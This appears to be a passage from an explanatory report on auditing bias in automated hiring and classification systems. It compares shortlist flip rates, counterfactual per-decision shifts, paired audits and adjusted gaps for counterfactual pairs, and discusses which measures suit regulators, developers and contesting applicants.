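The ratios that Yashwant and colleagues report measure the share of the original shortlist that stayed on it. The usual ratio of selection rates would always be 1, because each ranking shortlists exactly ten of 100 CVs and every version therefore has a selection rate of 10%. At a reported ratio of 0.84, eight of the 50 shortlisted candidates lost their places and eight others took them. The flip rate is then 16 out of 500, or 3.2%, which is within their 5% limit, even though 16% of the people on the original shortlist lost an opportunity.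 Because the shortlist size is fixed, losses always equal gains, so these figures cannot show whether one group does worse.

The ranks also cannot show a penalty that lowers every older disabled woman's score by the same amount, because each ranking contains only one version of the CVs and the penalty would leave their order unchanged. The raw scores would show such a penalty, but they rose slightly in all nine versions, by at most 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1.

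The evidence that the traits caused the movement is also weak. CVs moved by 4.30 places on average even with the most stable version, so much of the movement may come from the rewriting itself. The study has no control version that changes the wording but keeps the traits. It also reports only one run, and Yashwant and colleagues warn that the flagged result might not recur.

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tried to connect individual decisions to the overall disparity. Barach trained a logistic regression model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as a decision to advance a job candidate. The model used three protected traits (sex, race and age) as well as education, working hours and type of employer. For each person, Barach set the protected traits to a fixed baseline, calculated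 a new score and subtracted it from the original.

On average, the protected traits raised men's scores by 7.49 points and lowered women's by 7.95, a gap of 15.44 points. The model also advanced women 17 percentage points less often than men. Barach argues that the individual shifts add up to the group disparity. The derivation assumes a linear score:

score = constant + contributions of qualifications + sum of (weight × protected trait)

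shift = sum of (weight × (protected trait − baseline))

In a linear model, subtracting women's average shift from men's leaves the part of the score gap that comes directly from the protected traits, because a trait adds the same number of points to the score of everyone who has it. This may not hold for a language model, where a name may change the score of one CV but not the next. Even a logistic regression is linear only in its log-odds, and whether a trait changes its yes/no decision also depends on how close the person is to the threshold.

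The agreement was much poorer in Barach's other dataset, on reoffending. The average shift was −1.21 points for African-American defendants and zero for White defendants, but the gap in favourable decisions was 27.2 percentage points. The shifts leave out disparities that arise through other features, such as previous offences. In a paired audit that gives every CV both names, by contrast, the individual differences average to the group difference for any model.

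Barach's individual results also point in both directions. Changing the protected traits to the baseline reversed 8.0% of the census decisions, but only 0.90% of all decisions changed from rejection to approval. In the other 7.1%, the model had advanced people it would have rejected at the baseline. The 8% flip rate alone would overstate how many people the model had harmed.

Correcting all these decisions raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.80. The correction did not change features such as education and working hours, which are also related to sex. Removing the direct effect of a trait from every decision can therefore leave a large disparate impact.

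### Pairs that should get different scores

Both views assume that the two versions deserve the same result, which is not always true. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult but rarely the second, so a toxicity classifier should not score them equally. Likewise, changing "black power" to "white power" can turn an acceptable comment into a toxic one.

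Their experiment shows the harm in ignoring this. The baseline classifier had an average gap of 0.241 on toxic comments, and training it to give paired comments similar scores cut the gap to 0.004. But the classifier then missed 83 toxic comments it had previously caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these belonged to pairs that should have had different scores. After this training, the classifier also got 20 comments right that the baseline had got wrong, and none of those belonged to such a pair.

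Garg and colleagues therefore focused on non-toxic comments, where most substitutions should leave the score unchanged. This restriction is useful for measurement, but it did not work in training. When they applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to treat the identity terms as near-synonyms in all comments.

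When an auditor can say how large a difference should be, the gap can measure the error in that difference:

adjusted gap = average of |actual difference − appropriate difference|

If "That's so gay" should get a toxicity score of 0.8 and "That's so straight" should get 0.2, the appropriate difference is 0.6. A classifier that scores both 0.5 has an ordinary gap of zero and an adjusted gap of 0.6. The mean difference needs the same correction. Someone still has to decide which differences are appropriate, and Garg and colleagues note that the answer depends on the task and the users' culture.

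### Choosing a measure for a decision

A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring system disadvantages a group should start with selection rates, their ratio and a confidence interval for the difference. New York City already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit that includes selection rates and impact ratios. These can be calculated from real applicants' results, without a second version of each CV. Separate figures for each type of job would reveal some of the differences that cancel out overall. If the regulator also suspects disparate treatment, a paired audit is the better test, and the regulator should examine the gaps within pairs even if the mean difference is zero.

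A developer looking for failures needs the results for individual pairs, because wrongly helping someone based on their name is as much a failure as wrongly hurting them. The developer can compare the within-pair gap with a control to see whether there are likely to be failures, then look for them among the largest differences that recur in repeat runs. In the census data, Barach found 55% of the harmed candidates by reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts, compared with 6% for a random selection. This result is partly circular, because the same rescoring defines both the shift and the harm. Once developers have rescored every candidate, they can simply list the decisions that changed.

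Someone contesting a rejection needs evidence about their own application. The most direct test is to run the application through the model many times under each name and compare the acceptance rates. With 100 runs per name and an acceptance rate near 50%, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points, so establishing a small effect would take many more runs. The applicant would usually also need the employer or a court to provide access to the model.

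An explanation of a result needs checking. Barach describes a rejected candidate whose score would have risen from 28.1 to 66.3 at the baseline, but the three protected factors listed in the explanation account for only 21.5 of those 38 points. HUD warns that its tests were not designed to provide evidence in individual cases. A large average difference can support an applicant's complaint by showing a pattern, but an average difference of zero does not show that the model treated that applicant fairly.
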